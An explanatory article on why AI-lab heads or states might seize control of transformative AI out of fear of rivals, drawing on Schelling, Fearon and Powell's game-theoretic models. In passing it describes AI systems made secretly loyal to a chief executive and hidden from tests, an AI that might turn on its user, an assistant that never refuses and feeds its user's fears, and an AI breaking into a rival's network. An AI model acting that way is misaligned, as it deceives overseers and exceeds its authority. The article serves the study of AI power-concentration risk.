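# Seizing control of AI out of fear that a rival will seize it first

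## What a defensive seizure of AI control would be

A defensive seizure of AI control is an attempt to gain lasting power over transformative AI, made mainly to stop a rival from taking that power. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The idea is part of recent research on how advanced AI could concentrate power, which borrows heavily from older international relations work on arms races and the causes of war.

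Suppose the head of a leading AI laboratory does not want to govern anyone. She wants shared control, in which courts, elections, competing firms and foreign states keep checking one another so that no single person or group controls transformative AI. But she has come to believe that a rival laboratory, a faction inside her own company, or the government will soon use AI to end shared control for good. For a few months, her own systems are the best in the world, and she reasons that using them to take control herself would at least keep it from someone worse.

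Two published scenarios come close to this case. In AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the head of an invented company called OpenBrain expects the government to panic about AI and then nationalise his firm, regulate it out of existence or misuse its technology. He has his AI systems made secretly loyal to him and puts off deciding how to use that loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, tells a similar story. The fictional Nathan Reeves runs a centralised American project and fears that Pentagon officials will turn his work into weapons. He also has his AI systems made secretly loyal to him, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, he declares himself head of state. Fear is a larger part of Reeves's motive than of the OpenBrain chief executive's. The OpenBrain scenario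 assumes that its chief executive is hungry for power, and he enjoys being in control as well as fearing to lose it.

### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the laboratory head's reasoning needs five premises.

1. *A seizure is possible.* Whoever controls the best AI could use it to take power and then keep it. Whether a first mover really could win, and hold on afterwards, is a matter of sharp disagreement.

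2. *A rival will probably attempt it.* She cannot read her rival's mind, so she goes by his position, his past conduct and perhaps what she would do in his place. This raises an empirical dispute about how well frightened people judge such threats, and how often leaders have struck first because of them.

3. *Rule by the rival would be terrible.* It has to be much worse than shared control, and worse than her own rule too. Critics ask what entitles her to rank her own hands so far above his, given that he may well rank them the other way round.

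4. *Moving first would stop it.* On the opposing view a seizure brings on the disaster it was supposed to avert, whether through war, a counter-bid or the loss of control over the AI itself.

5. *Nothing milder would.* If oversight or an agreement could hold the rival back, the argument fails even for someone who grants everything else. The dispute here is whether rivals can make promises that the other side has reason to believe.

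The first premise depends on two terms. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on advanced AI in place of human supporters. Dictators ordinarily need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, but Forethought argues that sufficiently capable AI would remove that need. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against everyone else and to keep that position. Such a lead would extend the holder's power beyond the one country a coup captures, to something closer to the whole world. Davidson treats the two as separate stages in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. His best guess is that someone who wanted to control the whole world would do best to take the United States first, then use its wealth, armed forces and lead in AI against everyone else.

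The AI Futures team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator of the world range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over themselves. These guesses cover seizures from any motive, so they are not estimates of the chance of a defensive one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is attainable, because its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. They add that this doubt may not help much, because a foreign government that merely believes America is about to gain such an advantage already has a motive to act against it. The first premise can therefore motivate people even if it is false.

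### Two kinds of striking first

Strategists distinguish preemption from prevention, and the laboratory head's fear could be of either kind. Preemption means striking first in the belief that a rival is about to strike. She would be preempting if she had learned that the rival laboratory meant to turn its systems on the government next week. Prevention means striking now in the expectation that a rival will be too strong later, whether or not the rival currently plans to attack. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example of prevention between states in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025): if the United States were clearly pulling away from China and heading for overwhelming military superiority, China might have reason to stop it by force while it still could.

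Preemption and prevention call for different evidence. Someone who means to preempt makes a claim about the rival's present plans, which a leaked document or a good intelligence service might disprove. Someone who means to prevent makes a forecast about power. Even a rival who sincerely has no hostile plans could form them once he is strong enough, so his sincerity doesn't refute the forecast. The OpenBrain executive's fear is preventive. Officials in the story have not yet moved against him when he starts to plan, but he expects that they will, and he feels he is running out of time to act.

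### Four acts that are easy to confuse

People who fear that a rival will seize control of AI can respond in at least four ways, only one of which is a defensive seizure in the full sense.

*Racing* means trying to build the most capable AI before a rival does. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of such proposals, advocates present racing as a way to stop an adversary from gaining a decisive military advantage, not as a bid for American hegemony. The motive is thus the same as the laboratory head's. But merely building an AI takes nothing away from anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence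 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object to racing because the racer might lose, might set off a war, or might lose control of the AI. All three objections would hold even if no country meant to use its AI to subjugate another.

*Sabotage* sets a rival back but gives the saboteur no more control than before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes how leaders facing the prospect of another state's monopoly on power may consider sabotage or attacks on datacentres. Such an attack could start a war, but even if it succeeds, shared control of AI may survive.

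*Fighting for control of a company* can also start from fear of someone else's dictatorship. AI Futures Project quotes an email from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever replied that he and his colleagues shared the worry, and that OpenAI should therefore not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They were arguing over who should govern a firm, which is a long way from governing a state, but the gap may shrink. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their most advanced systems internally, warns that AI companies may acquire state-like intelligence and cyber capabilities without the democratic checks that states are under.

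*Seizing control of a state or the world* is the act that the five premises are meant to justify. It is much harder to justify than the other three because it takes power from people who hold it legitimately and deliberately ends shared control. An argument that shows only that a country should build AI quickly, or that a founder should not have sole charge of a company, falls far short of justifying it.

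### How much fear is enough

If each of the five premises is 80% likely and independent of the rest, the probability that all five are true is only about 33%. (They are not really independent. If seizures are easy, the rival is more likely to try one and the laboratory head is more likely to succeed.) But the laboratory head does not need to be sure of her premises to act on them. If the rival's rule looks bad enough, a modest chance of it may be sufficient reason to act, so the argument is better put as a calculation of expected value.

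Let C be the value she places on shared control, O the value of her own control, R the value of the rival's control and F the value of a bid that fails. Let s be the chance that her bid succeeds, and q the chance, as she sees it, that the rival will take control if she waits. Waiting is then worth

(1 − q)C + qR

and seizing is worth

sO + (1 − s)F.

The strike threshold, written q*, is the value of q at which the two are equal:

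q* = [C − (sO + (1 − s)F)] / (C − R)

The numerator is what she loses, on average, by giving up shared control to attempt a seizure. The denominator is what she would lose if the rival took over. Above the threshold, seizing has the higher expected value.

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, C = 100, O = 90, R = 0 and F = −20. Failure scores below the rival's rule because a failed attempt might leave the rival in charge with an excuse to be harsher. With even odds of success (s = 0.5), a bid is worth 45 − 10 = 35, and the threshold is (100 − 35)/100, or 65%. She should wait unless she thinks the rival is about twice as likely to take over as not. At s = 0.8, the bid is worth 72 − 4 = 68 and the threshold drops to 32%, so she could seize control even while thinking the rival would probably never take over.

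O is below C throughout, meaning that the laboratory head prefers shared control to her own rule. If she had no fear of the rival (q = 0), she would not seize control even with success guaranteed, because she would be exchanging an outcome worth 100 for one worth 90. Fear alone leads her to seize control. The argument therefore deserves attention apart from the familiar worry about ambitious people, because it can persuade someone who would rather not rule.

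The threshold depends heavily on her confidence, s. In this example, each extra ten percentage points of s lowers the threshold by eleven points, and if s is below about 18%, no amount of fear would justify a bid. The OpenBrain executive grows surer of his plan as he discusses it with an AI assistant that never refuses him, which raises s and lowers his threshold. Davidson gives some reasons for a lower s in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. A company head would have to hide the AI's loyalty, perhaps from tests that nobody has invented yet, whereas a president could openly demand loyal systems and claim the authority to do so. Other things equal, the company head's threshold should therefore be higher.

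In the formula, fear and ambition can also lower the threshold by the same amount, so an outsider would find it hard to tell which had moved her, and she might not know herself. In the earlier example, s = 0.8 and the threshold is 32%. If she comes to think the rival's rule would be far worse, at R = −100, the threshold falls to 16%. It also falls to 16% if R stays at 0 but she comes to like the idea of her own rule, at O = 110.

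The calculation gives her only two options, to seize or to wait, but she could also support transparency rules or outside audits that would bind her company and its rivals alike. If any such option is worth more than both, the threshold is irrelevant. The calculation also assumes that a successful bid ends the danger. AI Futures Project points out that an executive who takes power with loyal AI looks the same from outside as one whose AI is using him and will later turn on him. If there is a 5% chance that her "success" really hands control to the AI, and that outcome is scored at −100, O falls from 90 to 80.5, and at s = 0.8 the threshold rises from 32% to about 40%.

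Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, thought a risk of that size should deter the heads of AI laboratories, who already have comfortable lives. Davidson was not convinced, and replied that a company that had judged its system safe enough to release would see little extra danger in making it loyal to the company's boss. He conceded that a plotter would probably have to push the AI into the military faster than a cautious company would want.

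Finally, the formula treats q as fixed, as though the rival's intentions did not depend on hers. If he can see her preparing, that may raise the probability she is trying to estimate.

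## How mutual fear could push unwilling leaders to strike first

If the laboratory head and her rival are making the same calculation about each other, each might give the other a reason to seize control, even though both would prefer to share it.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave the classic account in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the American defence think tank RAND. He imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder means to shoot, and the householder, suspecting this, may expect the burglar to shoot even though he doesn't want to. Either man could then kill the other in what he sincerely believed was self-defence.

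### A game of trust with two stable outcomes

The paper became a chapter of Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he put numbers on the nuclear version of the problem. Each cell in the table below shows one side's payoff followed by its rival's, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Strike** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

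If its rival holds back, a side gets 1 by holding back too and only 0.5 by striking. If its rival strikes, it gets 0 by striking too and −0.5 by holding back. Each side does best by doing what its rival does, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both strike. In either, neither side can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a trust game or a stag hunt. Both sides prefer the peaceful outcome and will choose it if each is confident enough that the other will hold back.

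In a prisoner's dilemma, striking gives a player a better outcome whatever the rival does, so he would strike even if he were certain that his rival would hold back. Schelling's table would become a prisoner's dilemma if a successful surprise attack were worth more than peace, say 1.5 instead of 0.5. The laboratory head in the earlier example preferred shared control to sole control, so two leaders like her would be in a trust game. Leaders who preferred to rule alone would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would have a motive to seize control even without fear.

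### Schelling's search for a multiplier

Schelling was interested in whether fear could lead two sides to attack when neither had enough reason to at the start. A slight fear of attack might make one side slightly more likely to strike, which would frighten the other, and so on, until a trivial temptation had become irresistible. He called this a "multiplier" effect, and asked whether it could happen to two rational players who understood their predicament.

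He began with a series of probabilities: the chance that the rival wants war, the chance that the rival thinks I want war, and the chance that the rival thinks I think the rival wants war. He gave this up because no probability in the series determined the next. Each had to be guessed separately, so the series continued only as long as someone kept guessing.

He then gave each player a known probability, P, of attacking against his better judgement, through madness or an accident. Let h be the value of a successful surprise and −h the value of suffering one (h is 0.5 in the table). A player who holds back gets 1 if the rival does the same and −h if the rival attacks, so holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph, where P is the rival's probability. Striking earns h from a peaceful rival and nothing from an attacking one, so it is worth (1 − P)h. Holding back is better as long as

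P < 1 − h.

With h at 0.5, the limit is 50%. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to hold back. Each can see that the other has too little reason to strike, so neither has further cause for fear. If one player's chance is 80%, the other has to strike in self-defence, and the unstable player foresees this and chooses to strike as well. The chance of war either stays at the level set by madness and accident or jumps to certainty, with no gradual rise in between. Schelling got the same result when he let the players move in turn over many rounds.

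This finding challenges the view that fear must drive rivals to war. If two clear-headed leaders each know how dangerous the other is, and each knows that the other knows this, neither one's fear gives the other a further reason to be afraid. A spiral can start only if at least one leader is not clear-headed or lacks some of this knowledge.

Schelling described two ways mutual fear could make a first strike more likely. In the first, an armed householder facing an armed burglar may shoot from nerves rather than calculation. Seeing that he is nervous makes the burglar more nervous, and each becomes more likely to shoot. In the second, a group makes the decision. If the members of a council differ in how much danger they will tolerate, a few more of them will favor striking each time the danger rises, so a vote to strike gradually becomes more likely. A divided company board or cabinet could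 behave like this even if every member were perfectly rational.

### Warnings that can be wrong

Schelling's main answer concerned warning systems. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of Schelling's ideas, reports that by October 1957 the US Air Force was putting up to a third of its nuclear bombers on fifteen-minute alert so that a surprise attack would not catch them on the ground. The following spring, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about a press report that bombers had taken off because radar picked up meteorites and birds.

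A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In Schelling's model, a side that grows more afraid sets its alarm to go off on weaker evidence. This lowers its risk of being surprised but makes it more likely to "retaliate" after a false alarm, such as one set off by a seagull. Its rival is then in more danger and adjusts its own alarm in the same way, so each side's fear increases the other's. A war can start this way without either side deciding to start one, because each decides only how much evidence to wait for.

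Such a spiral can stop by itself. Whether it does depends on how many percentage points each side's chance of attacking rises when the other's rises by one. If the product of those two numbers is below 1, each round of alarm is smaller than the last, and the danger settles at a higher but steady level. If the product is above 1, the danger keeps growing.

Wilson points out that the two sides in this model are rather naive, because each reacts to the rival's current settings without anticipating how the rival will respond. But Schelling found the same resting point when each side understands how the other's system works but cannot see its settings, so foresight alone does not remove the problem. Both sides would be better off with less sensitive alarms, yet neither gains by relaxing its own alarm alone. Setting the alarms is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, even though the choice between war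 and peace is a game of trust.

The share of leaders who strike first can depend heavily on how many would do so if they became slightly more afraid. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of leaders will strike whatever they expect from their rivals, and that each ten-point rise in the expected chance of attack adds five points to the share who strike. If everyone expects 5%, then 7.5% will strike. If everyone then expects 7.5%, 8.75% will strike, and the share eventually settles at 10%. If each ten-point rise adds nine points instead, with the same 5% who strike regardless, the share settles at 50%. If it adds twelve points, the share climbs from 5% to 11%, 18%, 27% and upwards, until everyone strikes after eight rounds.

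### Spirals without mistakes

Leaders who calculate perfectly and suffer no false alarms can still frighten one another into the worse outcome, provided that they do not know how aggressive their rivals are. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved this for two leaders who each choose whether to build new weapons. Building costs an amount c, which differs between leaders and which each leader keeps private. Building alone brings a small gain µ, and staying unarmed while the rival builds brings a loss d. A leader who puts the chance that the rival will build at p builds if

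c < (1 − p)µ + pd.

Leaders whose cost is below µ build no matter what. Because a rival might be one of them, p is above zero, which leads leaders whose cost is just above µ to build too. That raises p again, so leaders with slightly higher costs also build. Every leader ends up building if F(c)d ≥ c at every possible cost c, where F(c) is the share of leaders whose cost is c or less. The condition requires that, at each cost, enough leaders have lower costs to frighten a leader at that cost into building. It holds if, for example, costs are spread evenly over their range, and an arms race is then certain however rare the truly aggressive leaders are. It fails if leaders with low costs are scarce, because each new group of builders is then too small to alarm the next.

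The proof assumes that every leader, even the most peaceable, would build if sure that the rival was building. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a later paper by Baliga and Sjöström, includes leaders who would hold back even then. Leaders who are almost as peaceable know that the rival might be one of them, so they hold back too, and a cascade begins in the opposite direction. With enough variety among leaders, the two cascades meet and the chance of conflict settles somewhere in the middle, as it does in the milder versions of the example above. A laboratory head who would rather lose to a rival than seize power therefore lowers the chance of conflict even if rivals only suspect that such a person might exist. She would lower it further if everyone knew her preference. In the 2004 model, no contagion can start if both sides know for certain what one of them wants.

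Doubt about the value of peace can have a similar effect. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, separate two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is the gain from surprising a peaceful opponent. The preemptive motive is the loss that a side avoids by not waiting for an attack. If both sides know all the payoffs, only the predatory motive matters, and peace can last if it is worth more than a successful surprise, F. But suppose that each side sees the value of peace with its own slight error. Each then has to wonder whether the other has seen a worse figure, and whether the other is wondering the same about it. However small the errors, peace between equally armed sides now lasts only if it is worth more than

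F + (W − S),

where W is the value of a war that both sides start together and S is the value of suffering a surprise.

If the 1 in Schelling's table stands for lasting peace, his numbers are exactly on this boundary, since 0.5 + (0 − (−0.5)) = 1. If the advantage of surprise grows slightly, so that a successful strike is worth 0.6 and suffering one is worth −0.6, peace would have to be worth more than 1.2 to survive. It is worth only 1, so it collapses, even though both sides still much prefer it to a successful surprise attack. This is the strongest case for the claim that fear can lead to an attack, because neither side wants a war and each knows almost everything about the situation.

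The same formula suggests that the most dangerous technologies are those that hurt the side that moves second far more than the side that moves first. Seizing control through AI would be an extreme case if the loser had no means left to retaliate, as the idea of a decisive strategic advantage implies. By contrast, Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that extremely destructive weapons on both sides can help keep the peace, because striking first makes little difference when everyone faces ruin. Closely matched projects could have more to fear from each other than unequal ones. A very strong side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a very weak side gains little by launching one, though the weak side must still be strong enough to make attacking it for gain unattractive.

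This argument holds only up to a point as the first-mover advantage (what an actor gains by moving before its rival instead of after it) grows. If that advantage is very large, leaders may come to prefer a successful seizure to shared control, and they would then be acting on temptation as well as fear. Baliga and Sjöström argue that, in war generally, a large first-strike advantage makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely than a game of trust.

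### Outsiders who can set off the spiral

Leaders learn about their rivals partly from other people, some of whom may want a conflict. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of manipulation, a hawkish third party can only make public statements or gestures. Their examples include the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000. Everyone in the model knows that this provocateur wants one of the two leaders, A, to be aggressive, but only he and A know A's true preferences.

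The provocateur speaks up when leader A is a moderate whom fear could make aggressive. The other leader, B, hears the provocation and becomes more likely to attack, and A, expecting this, turns aggressive too. The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A is not a wavering moderate and becomes more inclined to attack than if the provocateur had never existed. Both leaders would be better off without him, even when A is a hawk who shares his aims.

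Among AI companies, the provocateur might be an investor, an official or a well-known researcher who announces that a competitor is weeks away from taking over. Even without new facts, the announcement works if each leader believes that the other will react to it.

Mutual fear does not push leaders to strike first in a game of chicken, where a frightened player backs down. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that a dispute is a game of chicken when fighting would be very costly and the threatened side can avoid it by giving way. They add that a surprise attack might leave no chance to give way, and that high costs and a large advantage in going first could then make fear a reason to attack again. A laboratory would be playing chicken if it could see a seizure coming and bargain for a place in the new order, but it would have much more reason to strike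 first if it expected to find out only afterwards.

### What would count as a warning between AI projects

A laboratory watching for an AI-enabled coup would have to decide for itself what the warning signs were, whereas nuclear planners in the 1950s knew what an attack would look like on a radar screen. A rival might move computing power from paying customers to internal work, stop publishing what its models can do, hire people with experience in cyber operations, or let fewer employees inspect its most advanced systems.

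A company preparing a seizure might do all of this, but so might one trying to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its models. Good security requires limiting access, dividing projects so that few employees see the whole, and saying little about defences. These measures would also hide the secretly loyal systems that Forethought and AI Futures Project describe. The two companies would look alike from outside, and an innocent company would look more suspicious as it did more to prevent theft.

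Two observers could update correctly on the same evidence and still reach different decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 90% of laboratories preparing a seizure suddenly become more secretive, and that 30% of innocent ones do as well. After seeing a rival become more secretive, an observer who began with a 1% suspicion that it was preparing a seizure should raise that to about 3%, while one who began at 20% should raise it to about 43%. If both treat preparation as certain to succeed and have the 32% strike threshold from the earlier example, only the second observer would strike.

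Precautions can also look like preparations for an attack. Wilson describes the American bomber plan, under which planes would take off at the first warning, fly to an agreed point, and continue to their targets only if they received a further order. In April 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether the Soviets could be sure that such flights were not a real attack, and whether they might launch weapons in response. A laboratory that quietly prepared to resist a rival's takeover, with instructions to act only if the rival moved first, would give the rival the same reason for doubt.

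False alarms could start in ordinary ways. A disgruntled former employee might exaggerate, or a leaked memo might describe a security exercise without saying it was one. An AI system might also break into a competitor's network while pursuing some other goal, and the competitor would suspect the system's owner of ordering it. If a laboratory uses AI to interpret its rivals' behaviour, an assistant as compliant as the one in the OpenBrain scenario may give its user plenty of reasons to believe what they already fear.

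More rivals mean more opportunities for error. If every laboratory watches every other, two laboratories form two pairs of watcher and target, and five form twenty. If each pair had a 1% chance a year of producing a serious false alarm, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one would be about 2% with two laboratories and 18% with five. Schelling also observed that two rivals have less reason to relax their guard against each other when someone else might attack. He compared them to two armed watchmen who patrol the same building. Each would like the other to be slower to shoot, but the figure in the dark could be a burglar. He also cited work by Arthur Lee Burns on the danger that a third party might deliberately provoke a war between two others with an act that either of them could blame on the other. An intrusion into a computer network could easily be such an act.

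On the other hand, having several rivals may make a first strike less attractive. A laboratory that disables one of its four competitors alarms the other three. Unless it can overcome all of them and the government at once, it gains less by striking first than it would against a single rival. Having many laboratories might produce more false alarms but give each laboratory less reason to act on them.

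### Whether a laboratory has a first strike to launch

This reasoning grew out of nuclear strategy, in which each side had weapons it could use within minutes. The head of an AI laboratory has nothing comparable and could not take over a country on the day she received a warning. She would need AI far better than her rivals', access to the institutions she meant to control, and staff who either helped her or failed to notice. Getting these would take time, during which she could find out whether the warning was false. Schelling made a similar point about nuclear forces that could survive an attack, whose owners would have less need to react quickly to what might be a false alarm. The objection seems right for laboratories that still lack those means, and it is hard to imagine them in a sudden exchange like the one between the householder and the burglar.

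But fear can compound through preparations as well as attacks. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, leaders decide only whether to arm, not whether to strike. A laboratory head who feared that a rival would seize control might make her AI systems secretly loyal to her, intending to hold that loyalty in reserve. Rivals who suspected this would have a reason to do the same. Each step could be slow and seem defensive to the person taking it, but after enough steps, several laboratories would be ready to strike first, which they weren't at the beginning. In Forethought's story, Reeves has his loyal systems in place before the crisis in which he uses them.

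Governments could also act without waiting for better AI. If officials feared a company, they could occupy its offices or cut off the power to its datacentres, and a company that expected this would have some reason to act while it still could. If Chassang and Padro i Miquel are right, the government's greater strength should restrain the company, because striking first gains little against an opponent who will win either way. That restraint would disappear if the company's AI could disable the government's response.

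The pressure to strike first depends mostly on whether the victim could still hit back. Schelling illustrated this with the gunfighters of the Old West. Either man could kill the other with a revolver, but the one who shot first might survive, so there was an advantage in shooting first. If both had been sure of living long enough to return fire with a steady aim, neither would have had a reason to hurry. With AI, hitting back would mean that courts, armed forces or other laboratories could undo a seizure after it had begun. As long as they can, a frightened leader can wait and check her information. If AI systems could complete a seizure before anyone could respond, she might believe she had to act on the first warning.

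## How a rapid shift in power could make waiting look dangerous

Waiting can look dangerous even without a warning. Suppose the rival's systems are improving faster than the laboratory head's, and in two years he will be able to do as he likes. If she could read his mind and found no plan to seize anything, most of the reasons for fear in the last section would disappear. She could still worry about what he might do in two years, because he has no way to bind his future self, however sincerely he promises restraint now.

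Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a bargain to fighting, but the bargain fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, counted this among the few reasons rational states might fight a war that leaves both worse off.

Such wars are puzzling. Because fighting destroys things, both sides should be able to divide the undamaged whole in a way that gives each more than it could expect from a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a better deal exists whenever fighting is destructive, even if the two sides want something they can't divide. They could draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the destruction. But the loser could refuse to accept the result. Two companies in a contract dispute can avoid an expensive trial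 through arbitration if the result is binding, but no higher authority can bind states.

Better information doesn't solve this problem. In Powell's example of Britain in 1939, the more British ministers learned about Hitler's aims, the surer they became that they would rather fight him than satisfy him.

### The bargain in two periods

A simple model shows when a promise of restraint is not enough. A declining side and a rising side divide a total value of 1, of which 1 − δ comes before the shift in power and δ comes in all the time after it. A war settles the division permanently but destroys a share d of everything. The declining side's chance of winning a war is p1 before the shift and p2 after it.

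Fighting now is worth p1(1 − d) to the declining side. If it waits, the most that it can receive before the shift is everything there is to divide at that time, 1 − δ. After the shift, the rising side has to offer only as much as the declining side could then get by fighting, which is p2(1 − d). Waiting is therefore worth at most

(1 − δ) + δp2(1 − d).

The declining side fights now if fighting is worth more than this, which simplifies to

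(p1 − δp2)(1 − d) > 1 − δ.

If δ = 0.9, d = 0.2 and p1 = 0.5, fighting now is worth 0.4 to the declining side. If its chance of winning will fall to 10%, waiting is worth at most 0.1 + 0.072 = 0.172, so it fights, even though war will destroy a fifth of everything and it is as likely to lose as to win. If its chance will fall only to 45%, waiting can be worth up to 0.1 + 0.324 = 0.424, so it accepts peace. With these values, it fights if its chance will fall below about 42%.

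Powell's own condition is harder to meet, because he lets the rising side promise more. In his version it can credibly offer everything except what it could later take by fighting, so it can pass on the whole saving from avoiding a later war. That adds δd to the right-hand side:

(p1 − δp2)(1 − d) > 1 − δ + δd.

With the same numbers, a fall to 10% still leads to war and a fall to 45% still leads to peace, but the dividing line between them drops to about 17%. A rising power known for sharing the gains from avoiding war can therefore grow much stronger before anyone has reason to attack it.

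The rising side in this model doesn't want a war either. It would give up everything it has today to prevent one, but even that won't be enough if power shifts too quickly.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose that the declining side's chance still falls from 50% to 10%, but in eight steps of five points, with time for a new bargain at every step. Neither condition is then met at any step, and the declining side gives up its position peacefully. A shift that took weeks instead of years would leave the rising side with almost nothing to hand over in time (δ would be close to 1). Powell's condition then becomes

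p1 − p2 > d/(1 − d).

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a drop of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If war would destroy only 5%, a drop of just over five points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no drop is large enough.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemption. A side that negotiates instead of striking gives its rival the opportunity to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, war follows when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

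A bargain can also cause the shift in power that makes it fail, if one side has to give up a source of its strength. Fearon showed that states can trade territory in small pieces without fighting, as long as each piece changes the military odds only a little. A mountain pass or a river could change them abruptly. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent might be the weights of its best model, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run it. The laboratory could admit inspectors or share its safety research without becoming much weaker, but handing over the weights would quickly remove much of its advantage.

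### Attacks to prevent a monopoly and attacks to keep one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper by two RAND researchers, examines whether states might go to war over AGI. Its four variables, as quoted in Clark's AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

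Three of the four variables have close counterparts in the model. The shift in power is the fall from p1 to p2 and the time it takes, the effectiveness of an attack is part of p1, and the cost of an attack is d. The fourth variable has no symbol because, in the model, a stronger rival always takes whatever it can. Burdette and Demelash treat the rival's future behavior as something leaders have to judge. They count excessive demands by a stronger rival as a conflict, and leaders who don't expect such demands have less reason to attack.

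They find the danger greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that change will be rapid, and that being first will bring a lasting benefit. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders may think they have time to catch up. Clark sees a problem for people who advise governments, because officials who fully understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack a rival's project than officials who have never thought about it.

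Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. But they thought a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions, but the second refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive war.

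The stronger state would be the more likely attacker because a state with a monopoly on AGI is also a declining power if a rival is about to catch up. Its chance of winning a war might fall from 90% while it alone has AGI to 50% afterwards, as large a drop as the one that led to war in the example. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast. And it could use its AGI to make the attack easier and more likely to succeed. In a commentary, the research institute LawAI describes a hypothetical country that sets vast numbers of AI geniuses to work on weapons and cyberattacks, and suggests that it might be tempted to attack before its rivals reach AGI. Whether AI would give anyone that much of an advantage is disputed.

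*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from Fearon's theory that the risk of war is significant in the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). Its disagreement with the view that the absolute risk is low may be small, because a 5% chance of war between the United States and China would be low in absolute terms but still among the most serious risks either country faces.

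### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A preventive attack can take the form of sabotage rather than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government expects sabotage, none should think it worthwhile to race for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his coauthors also think the standoff should be strengthened.

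By the model's logic, sabotage is tempting because it destroys much less than a war does, so a smaller shift in power is enough to justify it. But the target can rebuild, and the saboteurs then have to decide again whether to strike.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article by Delaney from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims. For simplicity, it treats the United States as the leader and China as the country threatening sabotage.

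- China's leaders will expect to lose nearly all their power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He puts this at about 70%.
- If so, they will take action that delays American development by at least six months. He puts this at about 60%.
- If they do, the United States will back down instead of risking a third world war. He puts this at about 60% too.

The product of these is about 25%. The possible actions he describes include cyberattacks, covert damage to power and fibre-optic lines, missile strikes, and even nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere. He thinks the extreme ones are much less likely.

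The most basic objection is that the threat isn't credible. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined the proposal for RAND, and a follow-up essay by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats two of its criticisms. The first is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The second is that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Delaney replies to the first that computing power is still very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. He concedes on the second that predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than spying on a project's current progress.

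Deterrence also works best when everyone knows what will provoke a response. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is a single, unmistakable event, an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, so American companies could keep adding computing power a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious occasion to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can deter too, and that a few cyberattacks would show what China won't tolerate before either side did anything worse. That seems plausible for governments that read each other's signals well, but the false alarms described earlier make it less reassuring.

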